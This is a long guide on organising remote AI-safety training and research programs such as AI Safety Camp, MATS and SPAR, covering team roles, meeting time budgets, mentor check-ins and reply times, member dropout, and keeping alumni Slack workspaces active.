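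Jones still thought automatic removal could help if it worked properly, and very few complaints came from people it had removed correctly. It would be safer for the software to give the facilitator a list of names. The facilitator could then message each person directly to ask whether they meant to come back, and would probably recognise anyone listed by mistake.

When too many people leave a group, staff may have to break it up and move the remaining members. On the June course, this frustrated some participants and facilitators, who had to join new groups or change their regular time. In one case, BlueDot gave a group and its facilitator little warning and no chance to continue, which Jones thought was probably a mistake. Staff can ask in the cohort channel before moving anyone, because three people who enjoy their weekly call may prefer to stay as they are.

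## Running a remote research team

A research team has to work out its own next step, unlike a course group, which has set readings to return to after a bad week. At AI Safety Camp, team members are mostly unpaid and may live in different time zones, so the camp tries to settle as much as it can before a team starts work, beginning with a written plan.

### From proposal to team

AI Safety Camp required prospective project leads for its 2026 edition to submit a proposal by 28 September 2025, more than three months before the teams first met. An organiser then helped each applicant improve the proposal, mainly through comments on the document, and the camp promised at least one call to everyone who applied on time. The organisers judged only the revised proposal, considering whether success would make the world safer, what harm the project might do, whether a remote team could finish it in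 three months, and whether the lead had the skills and time to see it through.

For its 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp rejected a third of the proposals for restricting AI development and a fifth of the rest, but still worried that it hadn't been selective enough.

In its proposal template, AI Safety Camp asks leads to think about the first step, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. The least ambitious version probably gets too little attention, even though it is the one the team can still finish if two people leave.

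Once the organisers have published the accepted proposals, people apply to the projects they like. Each project's lead interviews applicants and chooses the team, normally three to five people including the lead. The organisers used to review these applications themselves, but this took more of their time than any other part of running the camp, and they were often unsure who would suit a project that needed particular skills. Leads usually know whom they want to work with for three months.

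The interview is also the best time to ask applicants when they are free each week and which app they check every day. If the lead only finds out in January that two members can never make the same call, the problem is hard to fix.

### Who is responsible for what

In the 2024 edition of AI Safety Camp, every team had a research lead, as the camp then called its project leads, and a team coordinator. According to the camp's call for team members, the lead guided the research, tracked milestones and changed the plan when it went wrong. The coordinator made sure meetings were scheduled and checked people's progress on their tasks. One person could do both jobs, and leads and coordinators did research like everyone else.

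In the later template, the coordinator is optional and the lead has final responsibility for making sure the team runs well. The lead can ask someone else to schedule meetings or do other tasks that could hold up the whole project, but has to be ready to step in if they don't get done. This rule is sensible, but the lead has to notice the problem first. A short weekly list in the team's channel, with a date beside each task, makes that much easier. Each task on the list needs just one name, because two people can each reasonably assume that the other has started.

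Some projects are easier to divide up than others. The 2026 projects on AI Safety Camp's home page included a video channel for which every member would write at least one script, so everyone had their own work from the start. A project on using consumer pressure to change AI companies had an initial idea but left participants to negotiate the plan. That may suit creative people, but until they agree on a plan, nobody has a deadline to meet. A third project advertised eight places: three for research, three for software tools, one for promoting the tools and one for coordinating the team. A team of that size could use separate channels for research and software, while a team of four needs only one channel.

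### Which chat tools the camp's teams use

AI Safety Camp's calls for project leads for 2024, 2025 and 2026 don't name a chat tool. Its 2024 call for team members doesn't either, although it required them to communicate regularly between meetings, so it is unclear whether recent teams used Slack, Discord, email or a mixture. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (Steiner, 2022) suggested that research groups of all kinds try working together over Discord and Google Docs, but this was advice from an outsider who had interviewed participants, so it isn't evidence of what the camp used.

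The practices of SPAR, a similar program that runs three-month AI safety research projects, are better documented. SPAR expects mentors to keep in regular contact with their teams on a platform of their choice, such as Slack, Discord, Signal or WhatsApp. It also has its own Slack workspace, where it asks mentors to avoid advertisements and excessive self-promotion. So even when a program has a Slack workspace, its teams may do most of their talking elsewhere.

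An AI Safety Camp team that chooses Slack may have to pay for it. In September 2023, Linda and Remmelt, the camp's two organisers, told prospective leads for the 2024 edition that they couldn't reimburse software subscriptions. In its later fundraiser for the twelfth edition, the camp budgeted up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. A five-person team would spend $175 of that on four months of Slack's Pro plan, billed monthly.

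Related teams have a good reason to share a workspace. The team for one 2026 project on AI Safety Camp's list planned to work alongside two other teams and expected some overlap in meetings and people. If all three teams shared an open channel, nobody would have to relay news between them.

### How a team spends 375 hours

In 2024 the camp asked each team member for at least five hours a week, including a weekly team meeting. Leads could favour people who had more time. Projects ran for fifteen weeks, from 15 January to 28 April. A team of five who each gave the minimum would have worked 375 hours in total, about as much as one person working full-time for nine or ten weeks.

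A one-hour call with everyone present takes five of the team's 25 hours each week, or 75 hours over the project. The table adds the assumptions that each member spends 50 minutes a week reading and writing on Slack, and that one person spends half an hour preparing the agenda and writing up the notes.

| Activity | Hours per week, whole team | Hours over 15 weeks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly call | 5 | 75 | 20% |
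| Slack | about 4.2 | 62.5 | 17% |
| Agenda and notes | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2% |
| Research and writing | about 15.3 | 230 | 61% |

Slack takes 50 minutes a week in this example, nearly as much time as the call. A second weekly call would leave only 155 hours for research and writing, so a lead should have a good reason to add one.

Other editions of AI Safety Camp have asked for more time, with a minimum of ten hours a week per team member in both 2023 and 2026. Over the fourteen weeks of the 2026 edition, that gives a team of five at least 700 hours, and a weekly one-hour call takes a tenth of them. A team whose members each work five hours a week has to be stricter about its meetings.

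### What to put in chat, a document or a call

Progress reports are the easiest thing to take out of the call. If five people each spend six minutes telling the others what they did, the reports fill half of an hour-long call and take up two and a half hours of the team's combined time. If each person instead spends five minutes writing an update in the channel and five reading the others', the updates take 50 minutes in total. Over fifteen weeks, this saves the team 25 hours, or five hours per person.

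Slack also suits questions that take little thought to answer, such as where a file is or whether an error message looks familiar. A member who works on Tuesday evenings and Saturdays may not see a question posted on Wednesday until the weekend. The person asking should therefore include any error message, a link to the code and what they have already tried. Otherwise the first reply will be a request for more information, and the answer may take another few days.

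A remote team should record its decisions in a shared document. The Apache Software Foundation's *Slack for ASF projects*, a guide for the volunteers who run its open-source software projects, allows them to talk on Slack but requires formal decisions and votes to take place on a mailing list. It also suggests saving summaries somewhere accessible, such as the project's wiki, and bookmarking them at the top of the Slack channel. A camp team doesn't need votes or a mailing list, but it could bookmark one document that lists the current research question, each decision and its date, and who is doing what.

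2i2c, a nonprofit that provides computing services for researchers, uses Slack even more narrowly. According to 2i2c's *Communication channels*, its staff communicate mostly in GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss individual tasks. They use Slack mainly for live conversation, and meet only when talking in real time would help a lot, for example when something is particularly complex or sensitive. Whoever calls a planned meeting posts the agenda at least 24 hours ahead so others can decide whether to come.

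Two organisations wrote these rules for their own use, and neither has published a trial comparing them with alternatives. They are still useful because both groups work remotely. But 2i2c's reluctance to hold meetings would probably be a mistake for a camp team. Its staff have jobs to keep them involved, while volunteers may need the weekly call to remind them that others are waiting for their work.

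The call is best for questions on which people disagree or don't yet know what they think. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organisers, wrote in reply to Steiner that conceptual research may work better through spontaneous conversation and flip-chart scribbles at an in-person retreat. For most remote teams, a video call is the closest substitute. A team running a machine-learning experiment can settle more in writing, because it can post a graph and ask what people make of it.

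### 26 teams and two organisers

AI Safety Camp's 2024 edition, run by Linsefors and Ellen, was its largest up to that point and had its smallest staff. The camp counted 130 participants in 26 projects in January, an average of five per team, and Linsefors reported 159 participants when it ended in April. Each organiser had 13 teams and 65 to 80 people, depending on the count.

An organiser could spend 15 minutes a week reading each of the 13 team channels, just over three hours in total, but it probably wouldn't help much. The projects ranged from the theory of AI agents to copyright litigation, and no organiser could easily judge whether all of those discussions were making progress. At most, they could see that a channel had gone silent, which might only mean that the team had moved to WhatsApp.

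The organisers didn't offer this kind of supervision. They told prospective leads that a project was "totally in your hands" and that the organisers were "just there at the start". Linsefors called individual feedback on proposals the biggest bottleneck in the system, which meant that much of the organisers' effort came before projects started. The cheapest budget for the following edition paid two organisers for four months and included no continuous support for teams during their projects.

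More money would not have much changed the number of projects per organiser. When AI Safety Camp raised funds for its 2026 edition, it expected to host 25 projects with two organisers or 35 with three, which is about twelve per organiser either way.

Organisers in this position would do better to ask every lead once a fortnight whether the team has met and whether anyone needs help. They could read 26 short replies in half an hour, then contact the leads who hadn't replied before reading anyone's channel.

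### Leads who go quiet

The camp's published accounts contain little about teams in trouble. *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, by a camp team (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), is fiction about AI agents that copy themselves out of control, not an account of a research team's failure. One reader recommended labelling it as fiction from the beginning.

AI Safety Camp (2023) published summaries of fourteen teams after its eighth edition, and one describes a team whose lead was often unavailable. The lead of Cyborgism, a project on using language models to improve human thinking, fell ill at the start of the camp and often had to put other commitments first. The other eleven members carried on and worked on six main projects. According to the summary, they "went above and beyond", but GPT-4 wrote most of the summary, so the praise is weak evidence of how well they did.

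The team may have coped because it was large and had divided its work into parts. Two people testing one idea don't need a decision from the lead every week. The team also had ongoing advice from an outside collaborator who was very experienced at getting useful output from language models. A team of four with a single experiment would have been much worse off.

A team can prepare for its lead becoming unresponsive by naming a deputy in the first call and agreeing how long the deputy should wait for an answer before deciding. Three days seems reasonable when people work five hours a week. A lead who misses a call but posts an agenda beforehand is probably just busy. If the lead misses a call without notice and has also left two direct questions unanswered, the deputy should phone or email, since another Slack message is likely to go unanswered too.

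Teams should also tell the organisers about problems early. During applications for the 2024 edition, the camp warned that replies to emails might take five days. If the organisers were equally slow once projects had started, a team that asked for help after two bad weeks could easily have lost a third week waiting, bringing the total to a fifth of the project.

### Plans that change

Research projects often change direction, and this needn't be a failure. Ellen wrote in 2022 that at least half of the teams in that year's virtual edition ended up exploring different angles from those their mentors had planned. One 2023 team set out to study variations on an algorithm meant to keep an AI from pursuing its goal too aggressively. It spent most of its time on the foundations and philosophy of agents instead, and still published its findings.

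A team member may miss the call in which the plan changes. If the others discuss the new direction only in a Slack thread, that person may spend two weeks on a question the team has dropped. The coordinator should update the shared document the same day and send a direct message to anyone who missed the call.

Unclear ownership tends to show up in the wording of messages. "We should run the second experiment soon" can appear in three consecutive weekly updates without anyone having agreed to run it. The coordinator can ask who will do it and by when. If nobody volunteers, the experiment isn't going to happen, and it's better for the team to know that early.

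Von Wendt's team dealt with a broad subject by finishing something small first. It listed ways AI could become uncontrollable and published a map of them, then picked two and wrote a story about each. According to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* index, the map appeared on 25 April 2023 and the stories on 6 and 20 June, so the team would have had a published result even if it had disbanded in May.

### Time zones

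Most participants didn't care whether the camp was remote or in person, although Steiner had expected them to. They tended to think they would prefer the remote version, but they hadn't tried both. Remote work still makes it hard to find an hour when everyone is awake. In January, a 9 a.m. call in San Francisco is at 5 p.m. in London and 10:30 p.m. in Delhi. The team can manage this for a while, but the person in Delhi is the most likely to start missing calls, and the others may mistake tiredness for a lack of interest.

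The clocks also change while the camp is running. In 2026 they went forward in the United States on 8 March and in Britain on 29 March, and India doesn't change its clocks. If a team had only written "5 p.m. London time" in its channel, someone in California who joined at 9 a.m. as usual during those three weeks would have been an hour early. A calendar invitation adjusts the time for everyone.

If no hour suits the whole team, calls can alternate between two times so that the same person isn't always up late. Someone who has to miss a call can post their update beforehand and read the notes afterwards. This works for someone who misses every other call, but a member who never hears the others talk will find it hard to stay part of the team.

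### Members who drop out

If one member of a five-person team leaves after five weeks, the team loses 50 of its 375 hours, or 13%. If two leave, it loses 100 hours, or 27%. The real loss may be greater, because the person who leaves could be the only one who can run the code. The camp's 2023 summaries list each team's members but don't record whether anyone left, so they don't show how common departures are.

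Stipends may help a little. For the 2024 edition, the camp had enough money left to offer about $1,000 to each team member who wanted a stipend, or roughly $13 an hour for someone who worked the minimum. When it called for leads for the 2026 edition, it had no funds for stipends and had doubled the hours.

People often don't announce that they are about to leave a volunteer project. Their updates get shorter and then stop, and they apologise for missing a call. As on a course, missed calls are a better warning than silence on Slack, particularly if the person also has an overdue task. The lead should then send a direct message offering something specific, such as a smaller task or two weeks off. A public reminder in the channel is more likely to embarrass the person into staying away.

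Some members will leave anyway, and a lead who makes leaving easy can get a decent handover. The person leaving should put their files where the others can open them and write half a page on what works, what doesn't and what they would have tried next. This takes less than an hour, and most people will agree to it if asked early, while they still feel some obligation to the team.

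## Mentor check-ins between meetings

A MATS fellow often needs an answer from their mentor, who has a job elsewhere and may be supervising several other fellows, whereas an AI Safety Camp team can settle most questions among its own members. Since 2022, MATS has advertised a minimum of one hour a week with the mentor, plus contact on Slack, and its *Frequently asked questions* repeats this for the winter 2027 cohort.

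Scheduled time with mentors varies a lot. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a research manager in the London office, puts the default meeting at 30 minutes a week, half the advertised minimum. Turner, who leads Team Shard at MATS, meets each fellow for about 45 minutes and has a weekly lunch with the whole team. Africa's page for applicants, *David Africa*, offers more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. A fellow with only 30 minutes may get through two decisions in a meeting and has to settle everything else on Slack, in document comments or with someone other than the mentor.

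Mentors also differ in how directive they are and how much technical detail they want, according to MATS (2026), and fellows spend part of the first few weeks learning how their mentor prefers to work. A mentor can shorten this process by saying in the first meeting where to send questions, how often to report progress and how long replies usually take.

### Two hours for each fellow

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows how much time their mentors spent communicating with them. The median was 2.0 hours a week and the mean was 3.0, so a minority got much more time than the rest. The figures don't separate Slack from meetings. If the median fellow had a one-hour weekly meeting, that left about an hour for messages, comments on drafts and extra calls.

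Two hours per fellow adds up to eight hours for a mentor with four fellows. Replacing four separate one-hour meetings with one joint hour saves the mentor three hours. The table shows the mentor's weekly hours under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Each fellow gets 2 hours | Each fellow gets 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No joint meetings | 8 | 12 |
| One hour is a joint meeting | 5 | 9 |
| Two hours are joint meetings | 2 | 6 |

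The 3-hour column is better for estimating a mentor's total, since the mean includes the few fellows who need a lot of attention. But a mentor with four fellows probably gives each one less time than a mentor with one fellow does, so the 12-hour total for four fellows may be too high. Even eight hours is a fifth of a working week. In the same cohort, 95% of mentors said taking on another fellow would slow their own projects.

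Some mentors combine individual and group meetings. On MATS's summer 2026 page, a mentor in agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and act, offers each fellow a weekly one-hour individual meeting and all fellows a two-hour group meeting. With four fellows, the mentor would spend six hours a week in meetings. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, schedules only a one-hour group meeting but often arranges extra calls to see how individual fellows are doing.

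Those extra calls matter because people may not want to discuss their difficulties in front of the group. In winter 2023–24, one mentor switched from group meetings to one-to-one meetings after fellows gave feedback through their research manager. The fellows evidently hadn't managed to convey that feedback in the group meetings.

Mentors on part-time programs have less time for check-ins between meetings. SPAR asks mentors for two to ten hours a week in total. Its earlier guidance recommended a weekly team meeting and an individual meeting with each participant every week or two. With four participants, an hour-long team meeting each week and a half-hour individual meeting with each person every two weeks would average two hours a week. A mentor who had committed to the two-hour minimum would have no time left to read Slack. SPAR advises mentors not to take on more people than they can supervise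 properly.

### How research management works

MATS staff used to offer coaching, called Scholar Support, to fellows who asked for it. In summer 2023, 49 of the 60 fellows booked at least one meeting, but ten of them accounted for half the hours. The coaches didn't usually meet mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. If both fellows had the same problem, everyone could easily miss the connection.

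In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and Ethan Perez, a mentor, tried a different system with Perez's fellows, who were then in the program's extension phase. Each fellow had a compulsory weekly check-in with a research manager, who asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether computing needs had changed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. The research manager summarized the answers in a weekly report, so Perez could see everyone's progress and problems in one place. Perez said the notes provided almost all the value of one-to-one check-ins and wished they had started sooner. MATS made research management its main form of support for the next cohort.

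In *About my Job*, Holmes describes a similar routine in London in 2025, mostly with fellows in the extension. Holmes met each fellow weekly for about 30 minutes to discuss progress and well-being, plan experiments, set goals for the next week and work out what the fellow needed from the mentor. Follow-up took roughly another hour per fellow, though some needed much more than others. It included commenting on drafts and writing the mentor a summary that left out anything sensitive.

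At an hour and a half per fellow, a research manager with ten fellows would spend 15 hours a week on this. AI Safety Camp couldn't offer the same to 150 participants, since it would take 225 hours a week, or nearly six full-time staff. Supporting only the leads of its 27 projects would take about 40 hours, or one full-time job, which is still more than its organisers could spare.

The reports can also make fellows less willing to trust their research manager. Mentors' endorsements help MATS decide who gets an extension, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from their mentors. If they think the research manager will pass on everything they say, they may hide difficulties from the manager too. One MATS research manager used to let fellows edit the reports before sending them to Perez. Other programs should do the same, because it takes little time and fellows can speak more freely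 if they know they will see the report first.

A reader of MATS's plans suggested that fellows gradually take over writing the reports, to learn how to keep a supervisor informed. A MATS research manager agreed that this was an important skill but thought fellows had too little time to practise it during the ten-week main program, and that the extension seemed a better time. In a program without research managers, participants have to write their own reports from the start.

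### The same rating as before

In winter 2023–24, 92% of the 56 fellows who answered MATS's final survey had met a research manager at least once. The meetings were meant to be weekly, and this figure doesn't show how many fellows kept going after the first one. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more because of research management and gaining ten productive hours over ten weeks. The median mentor also reported accomplishing 10% more, but gaining only four hours.

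MATS also asked how large a grant fellows and mentors would have accepted in place of the meetings. The median answer was $1,000 for fellows and $3,000 for mentors. These are guesses about a hypothetical program, and the people making them had often come to like their research manager. MATS had no comparison group of fellows without a research manager.

The nearest thing to a comparison is the previous cohort, which had Scholar Support instead. The table shows how fellows rated each service.

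| Fellows' ratings | Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 |
| Average productive hours gained | 22 | 21 |
| Median value as a grant | $750 | $1,000 |
| Average value as a grant | $3,705 | $1,711 |

Fellows don't seem to have found research management much better than the earlier coaching. The comparison is rough because the cohorts were different and research management reached people who might never have asked for coaching. Those people's lower enthusiasm could have hidden an improvement for everyone else.

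The case for research management is stronger on the mentors' side, since Scholar Support had done little for them directly. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of its value themselves, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. One said the research manager's meetings revealed small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have caught much later or not at all.

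All these ratings are for meetings and reports, not Slack messages. They support having someone other than the mentor ask every fellow the same few questions each week. We don't know whether these check-ins would work as well by direct message, though a fellow can hide a bad week more easily in writing than on a call.

### A direct message or a project channel

The descriptions that mentors write for MATS applicants often mention Slack, but they don't specify whether fellows should use direct messages or a channel. A fellow who has misunderstood a basic idea will find it easier to admit this in a direct message, but the mentor may then have to explain the same idea separately to other fellows. If the mentor is on a plane, nobody else knows that the fellow is waiting for a reply.

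A private project channel for the fellow, mentors and any collaborators avoids both problems. It is especially useful when a fellow has several supervisors. In the Anthropic stream on MATS's autumn 2026 page, each project has a primary mentor and may have co-mentors who come to meetings as needed. A co-mentor who has missed meetings can catch up by reading the channel. On a pandemic modelling project, the fellow also works closely with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group, who can answer questions while the mentor is busy.

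Fellows may post only their best graphs in a channel because collaborators are watching. If the channel has two mentors, each may leave a question for the other to answer. The Anthropic stream makes the primary mentor the default person to ask, which prevents this second problem if fellows address that mentor by name. Complaints about a mentor should go to the research manager instead of the channel, preferably in a call.

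### Regular updates or contact when needed

The AI control mentor who welcomes daily updates on Slack also spends the weekly one-hour meeting going through the fellow's research log, a running record of experiments. The log has the details, and the mentor can see from a short update whether anything in it needs attention before the next meeting.

Two MATS fellows from winter 2023–24 described very different mentorship. One, who considered mentorship the most valuable part of the program, had a mentor who read the updates every day, answered questions and sent new ideas several times a week. The other, who thought mentorship had added only a little, worked remotely and got almost no help with the project on Slack. In the last two or three weeks, this fellow met the mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to report what they had done. MATS selected both comments, and the mentors may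 have differed in many other ways, so the comments don't prove that daily updates work. But they describe what happened on Slack, unlike most of the evidence about MATS.

Daily updates needn't take long. A mentor who spends three minutes a day on each of four fellows spends an hour a week. The bigger risk is that the updates become uninformative, as when a fellow writes "still debugging" four days in a row. It would help to include what the fellow tried, what happened and what they will do next if nobody replies. Knowing the next step lets a mentor prevent a mistake with a one-line answer.

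Mentors have to read the updates, or at least react to them. If they don't, fellows will soon notice and stop putting effort in. A mentor who can't keep up with daily updates should ask for two a week.

Checking in only when needed takes less time and suits people who already know how to run a project. One experienced researcher in the winter cohort said they hadn't needed a research manager to stay on track. But beginners often can't tell when they need help, so they may spend a week on a flawed experiment. SPAR requires participants to write regular reports, which seems right for a remote program where mentors can't see how anyone is getting on.

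### How quickly mentors reply

Some mentors tell applicants how quickly they usually answer messages. For winter 2023–24, a team from New York University's Alignment Research Group said it typically replied on Slack within 48 hours. Several mentors on MATS's 2026 pages say they reply faster.

| Mentor or team | Regular meetings | Contact between meetings |
|---|---|---|
| New York University team, winter 2023–24 | One hour a week per project, occasional one-to-one and group meetings | Slack replies typically within 48 hours |
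| AI control, summer 2026 | One hour a week | Slack replies typically within two days |
| Scheming by AI models, autumn 2026 | One hour a week | Slack replies typically within a day; extra calls if stuck |
| Physical defences against pathogens, autumn 2026 | 30 to 60 minutes a week | Slack replies usually within the work day; longer feedback in Google Docs |
| AI for biosecurity, autumn 2026 | 30 minutes on Mondays and Thursdays | Replies typically within a day on Slack or by email; no help debugging code |
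| Pandemic modelling, autumn 2026 | 30 to 60 minutes a week | Slack replies usually within a day or two |
| AI forecasting and governance, autumn 2026 | Weekly | "Consistently available on Slack" |

The promises of faster replies mostly cover quick questions, so fellows shouldn't expect detailed feedback on a ten-page draft by the end of the day. For that kind of feedback, the team working on physical defences prefers Google Docs, where a comment can sit beside the paragraph it refers to.

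Waiting two days for a mentor's answer instead of one can add up. If a fellow asks one question a week that holds up an experiment, two-day waits would delay experiments for 20 of the 50 working days in a ten-week program, compared with 10 for one-day waits. It helps to keep a second task ready for these waits and to ask questions before the answers become urgent.

A promised reply time can be ambiguous. If a mentor promises to reply within 48 hours and a fellow writes at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline falls on Sunday. If a fellow in London writes to a mentor in Berkeley at 10 a.m., it is 2 a.m. in Berkeley, and a reply sent at the end of the mentor's work day arrives at about 1 a.m. in London, so the fellow loses a day even though the mentor kept the promise. Mentors should give reply times in working days and say whose working day they mean.

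If a mentor hasn't said how soon they will reply, a fellow can't tell whether the mentor is thinking about a question, has forgotten it or never saw it. Some fellows will send a reminder after an hour, while others will wait until the next meeting. If the mentor gives a reply time, fellows know they can ask again once it has passed. Mentors can still reply late, especially around conferences and holidays, so they should name someone else to ask when they are away.

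Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that shared a campus with MATS in winter 2023–24, communicates mainly through Slack and is relaxed about reminders. One team member said it was better for people to nudge each other periodically than for everyone to keep track of 30 unanswered requests. The same person guessed that switching to email would cut productivity by something like 30%, partly because someone who was stuck might wait half a day or longer for help instead of about an hour. Nudging works among colleagues who know each other well, but a new fellow may feel rude sending a famous researcher a second message, so the mentor has to say explicitly that reminders are welcome.

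### Fellows who are stuck and don't write

Mentors who reply quickly can only help participants who ask. Africa warns applicants against keeping quiet about problems to avoid conflict, and SPAR asks participants to tell their project groups about issues as soon as possible. This is good advice, but the people who most need it are the least likely to follow it, because they may be embarrassed or believe that one more day will fix the problem.

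A specific rule about when to ask for help is easier to follow than a general request for openness. A full-time fellow could agree to post in the project channel after half a day without progress, even if they can't yet explain what is wrong. For someone who works five hours a week, one session without progress would be a better limit. The mentor should respond kindly to the first such message, because the fellow will remember the reaction when deciding whether to send another.

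Mentors also have to notice when a fellow goes quiet. If a fellow who normally posts every day has written nothing since Monday, the mentor can ask on Wednesday what Monday's experiment showed. "How's it going?" is too easy to answer with "fine". A mentor with several fellows may not notice that one has stopped posting, which is another reason to have a research manager who speaks to everyone each week, whether or not they have asked for help.

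Other fellows can do some of this work. Some project teams in the Anthropic stream also hold more frequent meetings without the mentor, such as a short daily call. It's easier to tell a colleague that the code has been broken for two days than to tell a mentor who will help decide on an extension. The colleague may also know how to fix it.

Programs that can't afford research managers can at least keep a list of who has sent a report and phone anyone who hasn't.

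## Keeping a workspace in use after the program, and telling when it has gone quiet

Course calls and mentor check-ins give people a reason to open Slack every week, but most of these calls and check-ins stop when the program ends. Members then have jobs, degrees and other workspaces to attend to. If an organiser waits until afterwards to make plans for alumni, many alumni will have stopped reading the workspace by the time the plans are announced there.

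### Choices for the last weeks

The organiser can leave the channels open, bring everyone into one alumni channel, move the group to another service or close the workspace.

Leaving everything open takes no effort and suits groups that still have work to do together, but the channels pile up. EA Cambridge's summer 2021 course had 33 discussion groups, so three rounds of that size would leave 99 cohort channels. An alumnus who returns after six months may find that nobody in their old group has posted since they left.

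A single alumni channel is more likely to have new posts than separate cohort channels. Suppose each alumnus posts once every six months. A cohort channel with five members would get a post about every five weeks, while a channel for all 168 participants on the 2021 course would get 28 a month. The larger channel is also more intimidating, because a future employer may be reading it. Staff should create a new channel for alumni instead of adding strangers to a cohort channel, because the strangers could then read everything the cohort wrote there during the course.

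Closing the workspace makes sense when nobody wants to look after it, as long as members get enough notice. In *QS Slack Closing*, Gary gave members of Quantified Self, a community of people who track data about themselves, a week to save anything they wanted. The export covered only the public channels, and someone would have to convert it before people could read it comfortably. A member who was on holiday that week could easily have lost years of private conversations. Four weeks' notice seems fairer, and it should go out by email as well as on Slack, since the people who most need the warning no longer log in.

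It helps to ask each group, a week or two before its last session, whether it wants to keep its channel and who will look after it. Staff can keep the channels that have a volunteer and archive the rest, which stops new posts without deleting old ones.

### Moving to Discord, and sometimes back

When Electro-Smith, which makes electronic music hardware, moved its community from Slack to Discord, it promised to keep the Slack workspace open for at least 90 days after the announcement. That is a sensible period for a free workspace, because by then Slack has hidden everything members wrote before the announcement.

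Jagodic (2023), in *Moving to Discord*, gave no closing date for Slack. The maintainers of Decap CMS, a tool for editing websites, would be active on both services during the transition, and Slack would stay open "until it dies off". This spares people a deadline, but it may also leave both services half-empty for some time. Another open-source project set up a Discord server in early 2022, kept its Slack and let people choose. ConorOkus, in *Migrating from Slack to Discord*, later announced that the developers had decided to move everyone to Discord to reunite the community.

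The closest comparison for a training program is Data Science for All, whose second cohort moved back and forth between the two services. In a blog post by Correlation One, which runs the program, community manager Kelly Moreira said this had made it harder to stay in touch after graduation. Her colleague Kaylynne Hatch said alumni had been patient each time the community moved. Both were describing their own work, and the company didn't publish how many people it lost in the moves, so their account is evidence that moving does some harm, but not of how much.

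Even modest losses add up over several moves. If 70% of members follow each move, a group of 200 falls to 140 after the first, 98 after the second and 69 after the third. Going back to Slack wouldn't automatically bring back the other 131, because many of them will have stopped checking either app.

A program that wants its alumni on Discord should therefore move them once, while the round is still running and everyone is still reading Slack. The facilitator can hold the last few weeks' discussions on Discord, so that people have used it before it becomes optional. Hatch's team also had an alumni newsletter, which can reach people no matter which chat app they have stopped using.

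### Reasons to come back

The AI Safety Accountability Programme shows how a workspace can fail even when people want it. Its founder had just spent a summer at MLAB, an in-person machine-learning course in Berkeley, and hoped to recreate some of the motivation of being surrounded by committed people. At least five other participants had said they would like to join. Members were to post short progress updates, perhaps every two weeks, with optional weekly calls. They chose Slack over Discord by 14 votes to 6.

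The founder later added a note to *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* calling the experiment mostly unsuccessful and the group "no longer very active". One reason was that members had no single shared focus. The founder contrasted this with the Slack for ARENA, a technical course whose members share a set of exercises, and with another Slack for people who use the same software library to study the internals of AI models. The other reason was that the founder had planned the group's features from the top down instead of developing them from what members did.

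This is one person's diagnosis, without any message counts, but the first reason is convincing. Two people stuck on the same exercise have something to ask each other, while people who share a general interest in AI safety may not on a given day.

A new cohort can give alumni something specific to do. MATS's retrospective on its 2024 extension describes new fellows who set out to extend an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person. An introduction at the start could have saved them several weeks. Staff thought such introductions were feasible when one research manager had handled both projects but difficult across whole cohorts. A Slack channel could help if each new fellow posted two sentences about their project and alumni who had tried something similar replied. Alumni would only need to read that channel, and staff could email the list of projects to those who no longer check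 Slack.

Jobs are another reason to return. Many of the alumni MATS heard from found its Slack helpful for leads on jobs and collaborators and for discussions of current safety topics. Three of the 18 people who answered the follow-up survey had no paid position five months after the extension. A jobs channel has to offer more than public listings, because AISafety.com already has a jobs page that updates automatically from the database of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Alumni can share openings that haven't been advertised yet, or tell each other what an employer is like to work for.

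Somebody also has to keep the workspace going. CAT, a volunteer-run climate community for tech workers with more than 10,000 people in its Slack, advertised in 2026 for a volunteer community organiser. The role requires at least four hours a week for a year. With help from other volunteers, the organiser welcomes new members, deals with spam, writes announcements, runs the yearly survey and tracks how much people take part.

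If AI Safety Camp could pay its organisers only for the months around each edition, they would struggle to find even those 200 hours. A volunteer from a recent round might do the job well for a while, particularly if the term has an end date. Without anyone in charge, spam stays up and questions go unanswered, and people who return to find the channel like that probably won't come back again.

### Three ways to hand over

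MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot provide very different things once the main program is over.

| | MATS extension | AI Safety Camp | BlueDot Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who continues | Fellows whom MATS accepts | Any team that wants to | Any participant invited to the community |
| Money | Monthly stipend | None promised | Grants for some projects |
| Regular contact | Research manager and mentor | Whatever the team arranges | Clubs and other events |
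| Place to talk | Offices and the MATS Slack | The team's own choice | Community Slack and an open video room |
| End date | After 6 to 12 months | When the team stops | None |

### MATS: another few months of structure

The extension after MATS's winter 2023–24 program ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Fifty fellows applied, and MATS accepted 36 (72%). MATS first reported that about a third of the 36 were working remotely, but in its later retrospective it reported 45% working remotely, 45% in London and 11% in Berkeley, possibly because some people changed their plans. Of those who signed up for the London office, 17% used it little or not at all.

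These fellows still had most of the reasons to open Slack that they had during the main program. They had a project and a mentor, although mentors were usually in touch less often, and MATS offered all of them research management. Nobody dropped out. At the time, fellows generally had to find outside funding before MATS would accept them. MATS now arranges the funding itself, and its call for the autumn 2026 cohort lists a stipend of $7,680 a month. This removes one reason a fellow with a good project might have had to stop.

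Some fellows felt isolated or missed the energy of the main program. They suggested regular exchanges across the cohort and optional group discussions, especially for people working remotely. Alumni advised later fellows to use the MATS Slack, find collaborators early and plan for a mentor who might be much less available.

The surveys may understate the isolation. Only 16 people answered the survey at the end of the extension, and most of them were based in the London office, where they could attend weekly talks and meet other researchers. The comment that "many" alumni found Slack helpful also gives no number, so it is unclear whether five or fifteen people used the workspace.

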